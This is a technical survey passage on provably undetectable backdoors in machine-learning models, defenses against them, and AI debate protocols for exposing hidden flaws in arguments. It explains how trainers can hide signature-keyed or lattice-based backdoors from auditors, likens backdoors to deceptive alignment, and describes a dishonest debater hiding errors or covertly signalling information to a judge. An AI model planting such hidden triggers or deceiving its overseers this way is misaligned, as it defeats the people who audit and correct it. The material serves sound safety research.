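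*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for judging loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications the company has not seen and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to change a few insignificant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

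### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces a model h, with a dishonest one, which produces a model h* and a key. The key lets its holder turn an input into a very similar one that h* classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor A satisfies

| Pr[ A(h) = 1 ] − Pr[ A(h*) = 1 ] | < 1/nᶜ

for every fixed power c, once n is large enough. Here n sets the level of security, and an output of 1 means that the auditor suspects a backdoor. An auditor who suspects every model gains nothing, because both probabilities are then 1.

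A black-box auditor can only submit inputs to a model and read the outputs. A white-box auditor receives the whole model, including every weight, and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an auditor who has the model can also run any query on it.

### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

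Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove, assuming only that one-way functions exist, that a dishonest trainer can give any model a black-box undetectable backdoor. The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, which can be built from any one-way function. In such a scheme, a private key produces signatures and a public key lets anyone check them. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case the attacker chooses the output. An auditor without the private key cannot forge a signature, so every query the auditor makes gets the original model's answer.

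The trainer must also generate a pair of keys, add the signature check and sign each input it wants to alter, all of which takes polynomial time. An auditor who wants to find a trigger has to forge a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do. Seeing altered inputs doesn't help the auditor produce a new one. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The paper proves that anyone can convert a neural network into one about three times as large that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

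An auditor who can read the whole model may notice the signature check, but still can't find a single input on which the model differs from the original. Suppose the trainer claims that there is no such input. An opponent who recognizes the check knows the claim is false but can't give a counterexample. As in an obfuscated argument, knowing that a flaw exists takes little computation, but locating it takes a lot. Here, however, the opponent could point to the check itself and ask what it is for.

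### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box theorem applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have a single hidden layer. Training draws that layer's weights at random and then fits only the output weights to the data. A dishonest trainer can use the same training procedure and the data the client specified, but draw the random weights from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret pattern. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems in the worst case. If those problems are hard, no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights and training data.

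They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. The result relies on the difficulty of finding a few variables that account for much of the variation in a data set. Kunisky and Mao list this problem among those that are hard if planted clique is hard.

This backdoor adds almost no computation to training. A client could make the trainer prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model, because the proof would not cover the random numbers used in training. The client could prevent this by supplying the random numbers or having several independent servers generate them together.

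This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature-based one. The key holder makes the same change to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a more important weakness. An outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to inputs that work better than those the key provides. An auditor who cannot tell that anyone tampered with the model can therefore still find inputs on which it fails. Proving that tampering is undetectable does not prove that the resulting flaws are hard to find.

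### Extensions to larger models

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* described the 2022 paper's focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for its mathematical rigor. Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to a class of deep networks and prove that the trainer's secret key gives an advantage. In these networks, the first layer uses fixed random weights to compress n input numbers into m, and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The key is a list of numbers, z. Adding z to any input produces a clearly different input, but the network gives almost the same output for both.

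They measure the strength of the backdoor by dividing the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. A strength above 1 means that the key is useful. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 and little distortion, this is around 10²⁷, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

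With the same numbers, an auditor with unlimited computing power could guess correctly only about 55% of the time whether a given network had a backdoor. The auditor could find z by exhaustive search, but this would not prove tampering, because honestly trained networks of this kind also have pairs of different inputs that produce nearly identical outputs. No efficient algorithm can find these pairs, and an honest trainer doesn't know them. This flaw in honestly trained networks is closer to an obfuscated argument than a planted backdoor is, because nobody knows where it is.

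Other extensions are less practical or have weaker guarantees. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that, if two behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell which one a scrambled version came from. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this is far too slow for practical use, and the result requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach behind the ReLU result to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also deals with modern networks, but its evidence that the backdoors survive several defenses comes from experiments, not proofs.

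| Backdoor | Auditor's access | Detecting that there is a backdoor | Finding an input that exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Queries only | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| Signature | Whole model | May be easy | Infeasible |
| Random Fourier features | Whole model | Infeasible | Outsiders can do better than the key holder |
| Deep networks with a random first layer | Whole model | Little better than guessing, even with unlimited computation | Infeasible |

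The AI discoveries of late 2026 have not broken the lattice assumption behind the random Fourier feature theorem. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers, explains that the new quantum attack works only on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Other findings by Anthropic strengthen the case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, the kind the theorem relies on.

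### A defender who sees the trigger

All these auditors examine a model without knowing which input will trigger the backdoor. In a debate, the opponent knows which question is at stake. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a comparable situation as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class F. Every function in the class outputs 0 or 1.
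2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

Defense is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original. Even seeing the trigger before choosing f would give the attacker too much of an advantage. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 somewhere else. The function shown to the defender would then almost always output 0 on the given input, whether or not it had a backdoor, so the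 defender could only guess.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of work that began there, acknowledges that this restriction may be unrealistic. The researchers wanted to model an AI system that behaves well in training and badly when it recognizes that training is over. Such a system's triggers would depend on its own reasoning, not on chance. The same objection applies to a dishonest debater, who chooses where to put a flaw.

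With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the VC dimension of the class, is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of outputs. It determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender can be nearly certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

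The defender can win by learning what the original function f would have done. It runs the function it received on random inputs, learns a new function from the results, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. It repeats this with fresh random inputs and takes a majority vote. Because f and the backdoored function f* rarely differ, most samples contain no trace of the backdoor, so the new function imitates f even if the defender received f*.

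For example, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Christiano and colleagues' strategy uses about 200,000 inputs per round. The chance that any of them falls where f and f* differ is at most one in five, and a function learned from a clean sample is wrong on a random input at most 0.5% of the time. With enough rounds, their bound gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning. Larger samples would make each prediction more accurate but would also be more likely to include inputs where f and f* differ.

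The general learning method behind this bound takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class to any desired accuracy from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, which makes the defense efficient too. An honest debater might use a similar approach when its opponent's claim departs from a pattern the honest debater can learn.

### Defenses that look inside the function

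Defense can take far less computation than learning. A decision tree routes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are random bits, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf deeper than that.

Suppose the original and backdoored trees disagree on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, and the trigger reaches a leaf at depth *a* in the original tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger along both paths, and at least one input in 2^(a+b) does. So a + b must be more than 40. A random trigger almost always reaches a leaf no deeper than 20 in the original tree, so its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deeper than 20. The defender only has to run the backdoored tree once on an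 input and flag it if the path is unusually long.

Backdoors may be harder to detect in other functions. Thomas Read found a formula built from simple logic gates that has a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible pattern of signals at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any one gate. Checking each gate in isolation would miss the backdoor, just as a judge can approve every step they inspect in an obfuscated argument. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, because part of the new formula becomes active only on extremely rare inputs.

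Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defense is impossible for general polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker takes a circuit whose outputs appear random to anyone without its secret key, reverses the output on the trigger, and scrambles the circuit. Even a defender who is given the trigger can detect the backdoor only negligibly better than by flipping a coin. It is not known whether efficient defense is possible for shallow circuits, in which signals pass through only a few layers of gates.

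A defender with the original secret key could recompute the correct output and immediately see the change. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest giving defenders information about how the function was made. In a debate, this would mean letting the honest debater examine both its opponent's argument and how the opponent arrived at it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its defense to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The defense draws on random self-reducibility, which lets someone solve a hard discrete logarithm by solving random ones.

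Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 3 and 5 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for 3 + 40 and 5 − 40. The answers are 43 and 65, and a third call adds those to get 8. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common answer is wrong at most about 1% of the time, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

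For models that predict a number, the paper gives a similar method that works when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. The method picks two random points on a line through the input, runs the model on both and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer. It then repeats this and takes the median. An attacker who corrupted the outputs at many random points would make the model inaccurate overall, which the user can easily test for. The method needs no new labeled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables.

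The estimate is much less precise than the model's ordinary answers. With n variables, the model's error must usually be at most 1/(20n) of the error the user can tolerate in the estimate, so with 100 variables the model must be 2,000 times as precise as the estimate. When the true labels contain only ordinary random noise, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this loss of precision so that it grows more slowly than n. They also show how to produce an entire clean model when the true labels follow certain simple rules, such as shallow decision trees.

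These methods work only if the user already knows something about the structure of the truth. The 2022 paper offers another defense, averaging the model's outputs over nearby inputs. This requires the truth to vary smoothly, and an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all the nearby outputs. A judge in a debate might likewise reach the right answer without locating the flaw, but questions about physics or law rarely come with a guarantee that the truth is nearly linear.

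### What ordinary training can hide

In the theorems about undetectable backdoors, the attacker tampers with the model or its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers lose their cryptographic advantage if they can influence the model only through the labels on its training data. If a model learns to recognize triggers from labeled examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule that defines the triggers. Attackers therefore cannot feasibly use labels to install a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples.

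Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret known only to the attacker. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When reconstructing the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

The theorem assumes the defender has representative examples of triggers, which may be hard to get if triggers are rare. It is also about reconstructing the rule for triggers, which is different from detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger.

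A debater that learns dishonest habits only from rewards is closer to Kaneko's case than to a model whose trainer has tampered with its weights, which gives some reason to think that a similar model could learn to recognize those habits. But a debater could also learn to generate a new cryptographic secret in each debate and use it to hide flaws in its arguments. Kaneko's theorem does not rule this out, because it only limits what training can hide in the model itself.

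### From a hidden trigger to a false argument

Undetectable backdoors matter most directly when a debate is about a model that the dishonest debater has trained. For example, the debater could claim that a bank's model never approves an unqualified borrower. An honest opponent who could read the model might find a signature check, but could not name an application that triggers it. With the deep-network backdoor, the opponent might not even know that a backdoor existed. The opponent would then have shared everything they knew, but the bank would still have an unsafe model.

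These results are harder to apply to other questions. Whoever plants a backdoor has a secret that the opponent might discover, whereas in the usual obfuscated argument neither debater knows where the flaw is. A backdoor also stays undetected because ordinary inputs almost never trigger it, but a false argument has to present its conclusion to an opponent who may already know it is false. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, a defender who knew the correct output on the trigger would win immediately, even against a scrambled circuit. An honest debater who knows the correct answer still has to convince a judge who doesn't.

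A backdoored network carries out every calculation correctly, and its output is wrong only by comparison with the original model or the truth, whereas a false argument contains a step that the judge would reject on seeing it. The backdoor theorems do not show how hard it is to find such a step. Goldberg and Papadimitriou's result on long proofs is more relevant to that question, though it applies to formal logic.

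The judge can also make a debater explain itself, which is not possible with a network's weights. The judge can ask why a component is there, where a supposedly random number came from, or why the argument depends on an obscure mathematical problem. The judge could also supply the random numbers, which would prevent the backdoor in random Fourier features. These measures work better against a debater who has planted a flaw and must invent an innocent explanation for it than against one who uses a hard problem already present in the question.

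## When does refuting a lie cost no more than proving the truth?

Debate rules that restrict the form of an argument can make flaws easier to find. Under some rules, an honest debater can refute any lie with about as much computation as working out the right answer takes. Researchers have proved this for arguments short enough to write out in full. The corresponding theorems for longer arguments assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

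### Halving a computation

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. The running time can be exponential, because a program with 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states before it repeats one. Without debaters, an efficient judge can settle only problems in P. If a debater supplies one statement to check, the judge can settle problems in NP. Each further turn adds a layer ("Alice can make a claim such that, whatever Bob replies, ..."), and polynomially many turns are enough for every problem in PSPACE.

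Suppose Alice claims that a program will be in a given state after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and she also states the full contents of its memory at the halfway point. If her claim about the final state is false, then either the program doesn't reach her halfway state from the start, or it doesn't get from there to her final state. Bob picks a half that is wrong, and Alice states the memory contents at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this, and after 100 rounds a single step is left for the judge to check.

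Bob has to know which half is wrong. He can find out by running the program to the midpoint and comparing his result with Alice's, but that takes 2⁹⁹ steps, or about 20,000 years at a billion billion steps per second. An honest Alice would need just as long to compute the midpoint. The theorem assumes that debaters have no such limits. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy because they don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

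The same game works with efficient debaters if the computation is short. For a program that takes a million steps, Bob can rerun the part still in dispute in each round, which adds up to fewer than two million steps.

### What efficient debaters can establish

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that cross-examination in theory extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to write out and check. This result also requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could do without it by using compact internal concepts to navigate arguments far too long to write down. They came to think this was too optimistic, so they limit efficient debaters to the class MA.

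MA stands for Merlin-Arthur, after a wizard who supplies a proof and a king who checks it. A problem is in MA if there is an efficient checking procedure M, which may use random numbers, and a polynomial limit p(n) on the length of proofs, such that:

- if the answer is yes, some proof of length p(n) makes M accept with probability above 2/3;
- if the answer is no, every proof of that length makes M accept with probability below 1/3.

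Running M 101 times and taking the majority result reduces the chance of a mistake to less than one in a thousand.

The limit arises because an efficient debater has time to write only a polynomially long argument, and the error in an obfuscated argument can be hidden in the part left unwritten. Barnes and Christiano offer the limit as an analogy from complexity theory and do not prove it for debate.

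### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) show how efficient debaters can settle problems within this limit. They call their method doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge need little computation. They point out that a theorem that allows the honest debater unlimited computing power may describe a debate that an honest language model could win only by searching through every possible solution.

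The debaters and the judge start with the same instructions, which take T steps to carry out and may include questions for the human oracle. Alice claims that the instructions lead to the answer yes, and Bob disputes this.

1. Alice writes a full transcript with the result of every step, including her prediction of what a person would say in reply to each question.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
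3. The judge reads those entries and checks that one step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

If carrying out the instructions takes time T, the honest debater needs only slightly more, O(T log T). The judge needs O(l log T) time, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. For example, if the task is to check a contract of 10,000 sentences, a person may have to assess only one of them.

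A liar gains nothing from unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice is lying. Bob carries out the instructions himself and compares his transcript with hers. The final entries differ, so there is a first entry where the transcripts differ. All earlier entries agree, so Alice's entry doesn't follow from the entries it depends on, and the judge will reject it. Alice can spend as long as she likes choosing where to put the error, but there are only T places for it, and Bob has computed the correct entry for all of them. If Bob is the liar, every step in Alice's transcript is correct and he has no error to point to. Locating an error therefore takes no more computation than finding the answer honestly.

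Fixing the instructions in advance also rules out the factoring trick. If the instructions are to run a Miller-Rabin test on RSA-2048 with an agreed list of random values, a debater who claims the number is prime has to write out the test's multiplications and can't split the possible factors into ranges instead.

The instructions can also describe how to check a solution that Alice supplies, such as a plan with reasons for each part. Bob can refute a bad plan by carrying out the check, even if he doesn't know whether a good plan exists. The time limit allows for checking a plan but not for finding one, so an honest Alice must already have a good plan.

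Bob's role is hard to replace. Classical theorems let an efficient judge verify long computations with the help of one untrusted system, but they require every step to be mathematically defined, and they fail when steps rely on a black box such as human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, a judge without a second debater has to check them all.

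A judge needs only one system if the result is robust. For example, if the result would change only when more than 1% of the answers were wrong, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing a false result. Chen and colleagues build protocols on this idea, with further checks that the system has reported the right questions as well as the right answers.

### How little the judge has to read

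The judge's share of the work can be very small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge must read from the question and the transcript. In their basic protocol, the question is what a circuit of s logic gates will output. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and the values of that gate and its two inputs, which take one bit each. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

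This is close to the minimum. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read lowers that minimum by at most about three bits.

The 2026 paper also proves that a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by reading O(log n) bits. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out, gate by gate, the computation the judge would have done to decide the winner, and Bob points to a mistake in it. For a million-bit question, the lower limit is around 20 bits, though the paper gives that figure however complex the problem. If the judge's computation had n³ gates, the paper's formula would give 63 bits, which is still very few.

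These results assume debaters with unlimited computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the case of efficient debaters. Evaluating a million gates takes little computation, so an efficient Bob could play the basic protocol. In the debate over 2¹⁰⁰ steps, he would still have to find the wrong half, and having the judge read less doesn't reduce the computation he needs to find it.

### When people's answers vary

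People disagree, and the same person may answer a question differently on different days. In the main theorem of the 2023 paper, each human answer is therefore random, with some probability of being yes.

Random answers give Alice a new way to cheat. She could choose a series of answers that are plausible one at a time but extremely unlikely together. Irving and colleagues described this problem in 2018 and left it open. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states the probability of a yes at each step, and the debaters then draw the answer together. Copies of the two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the numbers, drop any whole part, and record a yes if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so a liar can't control the outcome.

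Alice could also shift every stated probability by an amount too small to notice. Suppose the final answer is yes only if people answer yes to all of 1,000 questions, and each answer is yes with probability 99.97%. The final answer is yes 74% of the time. If Alice lowers each probability by a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.87%, the final answer is yes only 27% of the time, so the more likely answer changes from yes to no.

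The theorem limits this effect with a condition on the instructions M. They are K-Lipschitz at the human oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

sup over x of | Pr[M^O(x) = 1] − Pr[M^O′(x) = 1] | < K × sup over z of | Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1] |.

Here "sup" means the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound), x is the input to the whole task, z is a single question to the oracle, and 1 means yes. If the probability of each oracle answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. In the example with 1,000 questions, K is at least 468. If the final answer were a majority vote over 1,000 questions, each with a 90% chance of a yes, K could be less than 3, because the probabilities would have to fall by about 40 points to change the result. Later protocols for recursive debate use a related robustness measure called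 stability.

When Bob disputes one of Alice's probabilities, the judge asks many people that question and compares their answers with her figure. Shifts of about 1/K can matter, and detecting a shift that small takes on the order of K² answers. In the theorem, the judge uses O(K²) human judgements, and the honest debater runs in O(K²T log T) time and wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that probability.

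K can be as large as T, because small shifts in T answers can add up to a change T times as large. The judge would then need on the order of T² answers, while asking people every question would take only T. The protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, so instructions with 10,000 steps need a K well below 100. The constants in the proof are also so large that, even when K is 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Less cautious constants would reduce this number, but doubling K would still quadruple it.

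Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run a specified statistical analysis. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters about that study alone. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

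Such a review suits the protocol if its conclusion would survive slightly different standards for including studies, but not if the conclusion requires hundreds of borderline decisions all to go the same way. The protocol also guarantees only that Alice has predicted people's judgements accurately, so if most raters would miss a flaw, an honest debater has to report that they would miss it.

The allowance for small errors leaves a debater some freedom even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that Alice can shift her probabilities slightly, still win, and use the pattern of shifts to convey information the judge never asked for. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an extra check for shifts that persist over many rounds, though it requires more work from the judge.

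### The cost of a complete transcript

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out an argument that a person could check step by step, so Li and colleagues describe it as solving a more limited class of problems than the 2018 protocol. Bob must also predict human answers accurately, or he may dispute a step that the judge will accept.

Such an argument may be too long to be practical even when an AI system can easily find the answer. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument in a reasonable time that would show a layperson why.

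*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether a human-checkable version of an AI system's reasoning must at least exist. Human judgement and the system's reasoning are both computations, so if standard computers can efficiently simulate any computation, translating one into the other should lengthen it only polynomially. But a polynomial can be as large as n¹⁰⁰, which would turn ten steps into 10¹⁰⁰. The essay also describes a hypothetical model that has learned shortcuts from its training data, for which the human-checkable argument is about as long as the whole data set.

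### How recursion brings the problem back

The essay models this gap with two oracles. H represents human judgement, and D represents what the AI system has learned. Each answers a question with yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. For those, asking H a longer series of questions leads to the same answer.

Suppose Alice's argument has T = 10,000 steps, each of which is a question for D, and a person would need another 10,000 steps to check any one of them. The complete human-checkable transcript has T², or 100 million, steps. Recursive debate seems to avoid most of this work:

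1. Alice writes out her 10,000 steps.
2. Bob disputes one of them.
3. Alice expands that step into 10,000 steps that a person could check.
4. Bob names one of these, and the judge checks it.

Alice has written only 2T steps, or 20,000. The difference grows quickly with more levels. With five levels, the full argument would have 10²⁰ steps, but Alice would write only 50,000.

This works if D can correctly answer every question in the first 10,000 steps. Bob compares Alice's answers with D's, disputes one that differs, and then finds the wrong step in her expansion of it. The refutation takes about as much computation as the argument did.

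But Alice can choose questions to which D's answer is "I don't know" and write yes or no to each anyway. If exactly one of her answers is wrong, Bob can't tell which. If he picks one at random, he finds the error in one debate out of 10,000. To be sure of finding it, he has to expand all 10,000 steps, which takes the 100 million steps that recursion was supposed to avoid. With five levels, he would have to choose blindly four times, with a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of success. The factoring argument has this form, with one question for each range of possible factors.

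In doubly-efficient debate, Bob could refute any lie because he had computed every step himself. Recursion saves computation by leaving most steps unexpanded, and the liar can put the error in any of them. Bob knows that Alice is guessing, since D doesn't know the answers, but he can't prove it by pointing to one step. The 2024 proposal to test Alice on similar questions with known answers was meant to let him prove it.

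## Can an honest opponent win without finding the flaw?

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, lets Bob defeat a false argument without naming a wrong step. He estimates the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If she doesn't know where her own argument fails, she can't reliably say which estimates are too high.

### The rules

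Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. The debate then runs for d rounds:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers. Together these imply an estimate for each subclaim and a new estimate for the claim itself.
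4. If the new estimate for the claim differs from the old one, Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, along with Bob's estimate for it.

After the last round, the judge decides whether the one remaining subclaim is true. Alice's payoff is s × (t − p), where p is Bob's estimate, t is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if false, and s is +1, −1 or 0 depending on whether she said "too low", "too high" or "about right". Step 4 uses the same formula, with the new estimate in place of t. In both cases, Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's.

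The stakes start small and grow by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 for the judge's ruling. Alice also receives an opening reward of up to 1/ρ^(d+1), in proportion to the probability Bob gives her answer. ρ measures how fragile an argument the rules allow.

### One wrong subclaim among ten

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says the claim is certainly false and each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, and Alice gains nothing in step 4.

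Alice picks a subclaim. It is probably one of the nine true ones, in which case Bob's estimate is too low by 1/10. She splits it into ten more. Bob still sees a 1 in 10 chance that the error lies in this branch, so he spreads that chance over the new subclaims and gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks one, and the judge rules on it. It is true in 99 debates out of 100, and in those Bob was off by only 1/100.

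Alice would win all 99 debates under ordinary recursive debate. Here, if she bets that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 1/100 in each of those 99 debates and loses 99/100 in the other one, for a total of zero. Betting that it is too high also averages zero.

Bob can play the RSA-2048 debate this way. He runs a primality test, announces that a factor exists, and gives each interval a probability proportional to how likely a factor is to lie there. This takes little more computation than knowing that the claim is false.

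### Protecting an honest prover

Bob might also lie about a true claim, and he could try to hide a large lie by spreading it over many small errors. Stability limits how far he can spread it. Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, and M the rule that combines them. A breakdown is ρ-stable if every probability distribution Q over possible answers z satisfies

Pr[ M(z) ≠ M(z*) ] ≤ ρ × maxᵢ Pr[ zᵢ ≠ zᵢ* ],

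where z comes from Q, and zᵢ is the answer to subclaim i. If none of Bob's estimates for the subclaims is off by more than 1%, the estimate they imply for the claim is off by at most ρ%. Ten subclaims that must all be true give a ρ of 10, because Bob can put each at 90% and the conclusion at zero, as he did above. An argument that needs only most of its subclaims has a lower ρ, which Li and colleagues identify with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity.

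Suppose ρ is 2 and the debate has three rounds. The stakes are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 in the three rounds, and 1 for the judge's ruling. The opening payment is at most 1/16. Bob gives a true claim a probability of zero, which saves him that payment. To stay consistent, he must then be off by at least 1/2 on some subclaim, and an honest Alice who knows the correct answers picks that one. His error is still at least 1/4 after the second round and 1/8 after the third, so the judge's ruling costs him at least 1/8.

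Bob does no better by returning to the truth earlier. If he returns in the first round, his estimate for the claim jumps by 1 at a stake of 1/8. If he waits until the second round, it jumps by at least 1/2 at a stake of 1/4. Either way, he loses at least 1/8, which is twice what he saved.

### The two halves of the theorem

The protocol's main theorem, in the corrected version of July 2026, covers both kinds of dishonesty.

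- **Completeness:** Suppose Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her breakdown on all but a fraction γ of questions, and the breakdown is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, an honest Alice earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computation Bob uses.
- **Soundness:** For any strategy of Alice's and any η > 0, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below Pr[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η. A circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) can carry it out, where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate may consult Alice's strategy.

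An Alice who always lies therefore earns less than η, while an honest Alice can guarantee herself about 1/ρ^(d+1). The soundness half requires neither a stable argument nor subclaims that anyone can answer, so it covers obfuscated arguments.

Completeness needs both of its conditions. Irving pointed out that stability alone would be too easy to satisfy, because a standard algebraic technique can recode any problem so that a lot of independent evidence supports the answer. That evidence would be useless if Alice could not work out what it showed.

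### What the bound allows

The factor q·2^(3q) is 128 when Alice offers two subclaims per round and about 10.7 billion when she offers ten. It grows so fast because Bob assigns a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of answers, which is 1,024 for ten subclaims.

The more rounds a debate has, the smaller η must be. Unless η is smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds, the theorem allows a liar to earn as much as an honest prover. The factor 1/η² must therefore exceed ρ^(2d+2). With ρ = 2, this lower bound is 256 for three rounds and about 4.2 million for ten. With ρ = 10, it is 10²² for ten rounds.

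A full argument has q^d final subclaims, so the bound grows more slowly than the argument only if q is larger than ρ². With q = 10 and ρ = 2, each extra round multiplies the number of final subclaims by ten and the bound by roughly four. But the bound starts out much larger. For a 1,000-bit question, with η set at 1% of 1/ρ^(d+1), it drops below the number of final subclaims only at 53 rounds, when the argument would have 10⁵³ of them, and that is even ignoring the constant factor in the O notation.

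The bound is an upper limit, so a real estimator might need far less computation. But for arguments of any practical size, the theorem does not establish that refuting a lie this way takes less computation than reading the whole argument. The theorem is useful because it shows how the required computation grows, and that it does not depend on how hard the individual subclaims are.

### Estimates that the prover cannot tell from the truth

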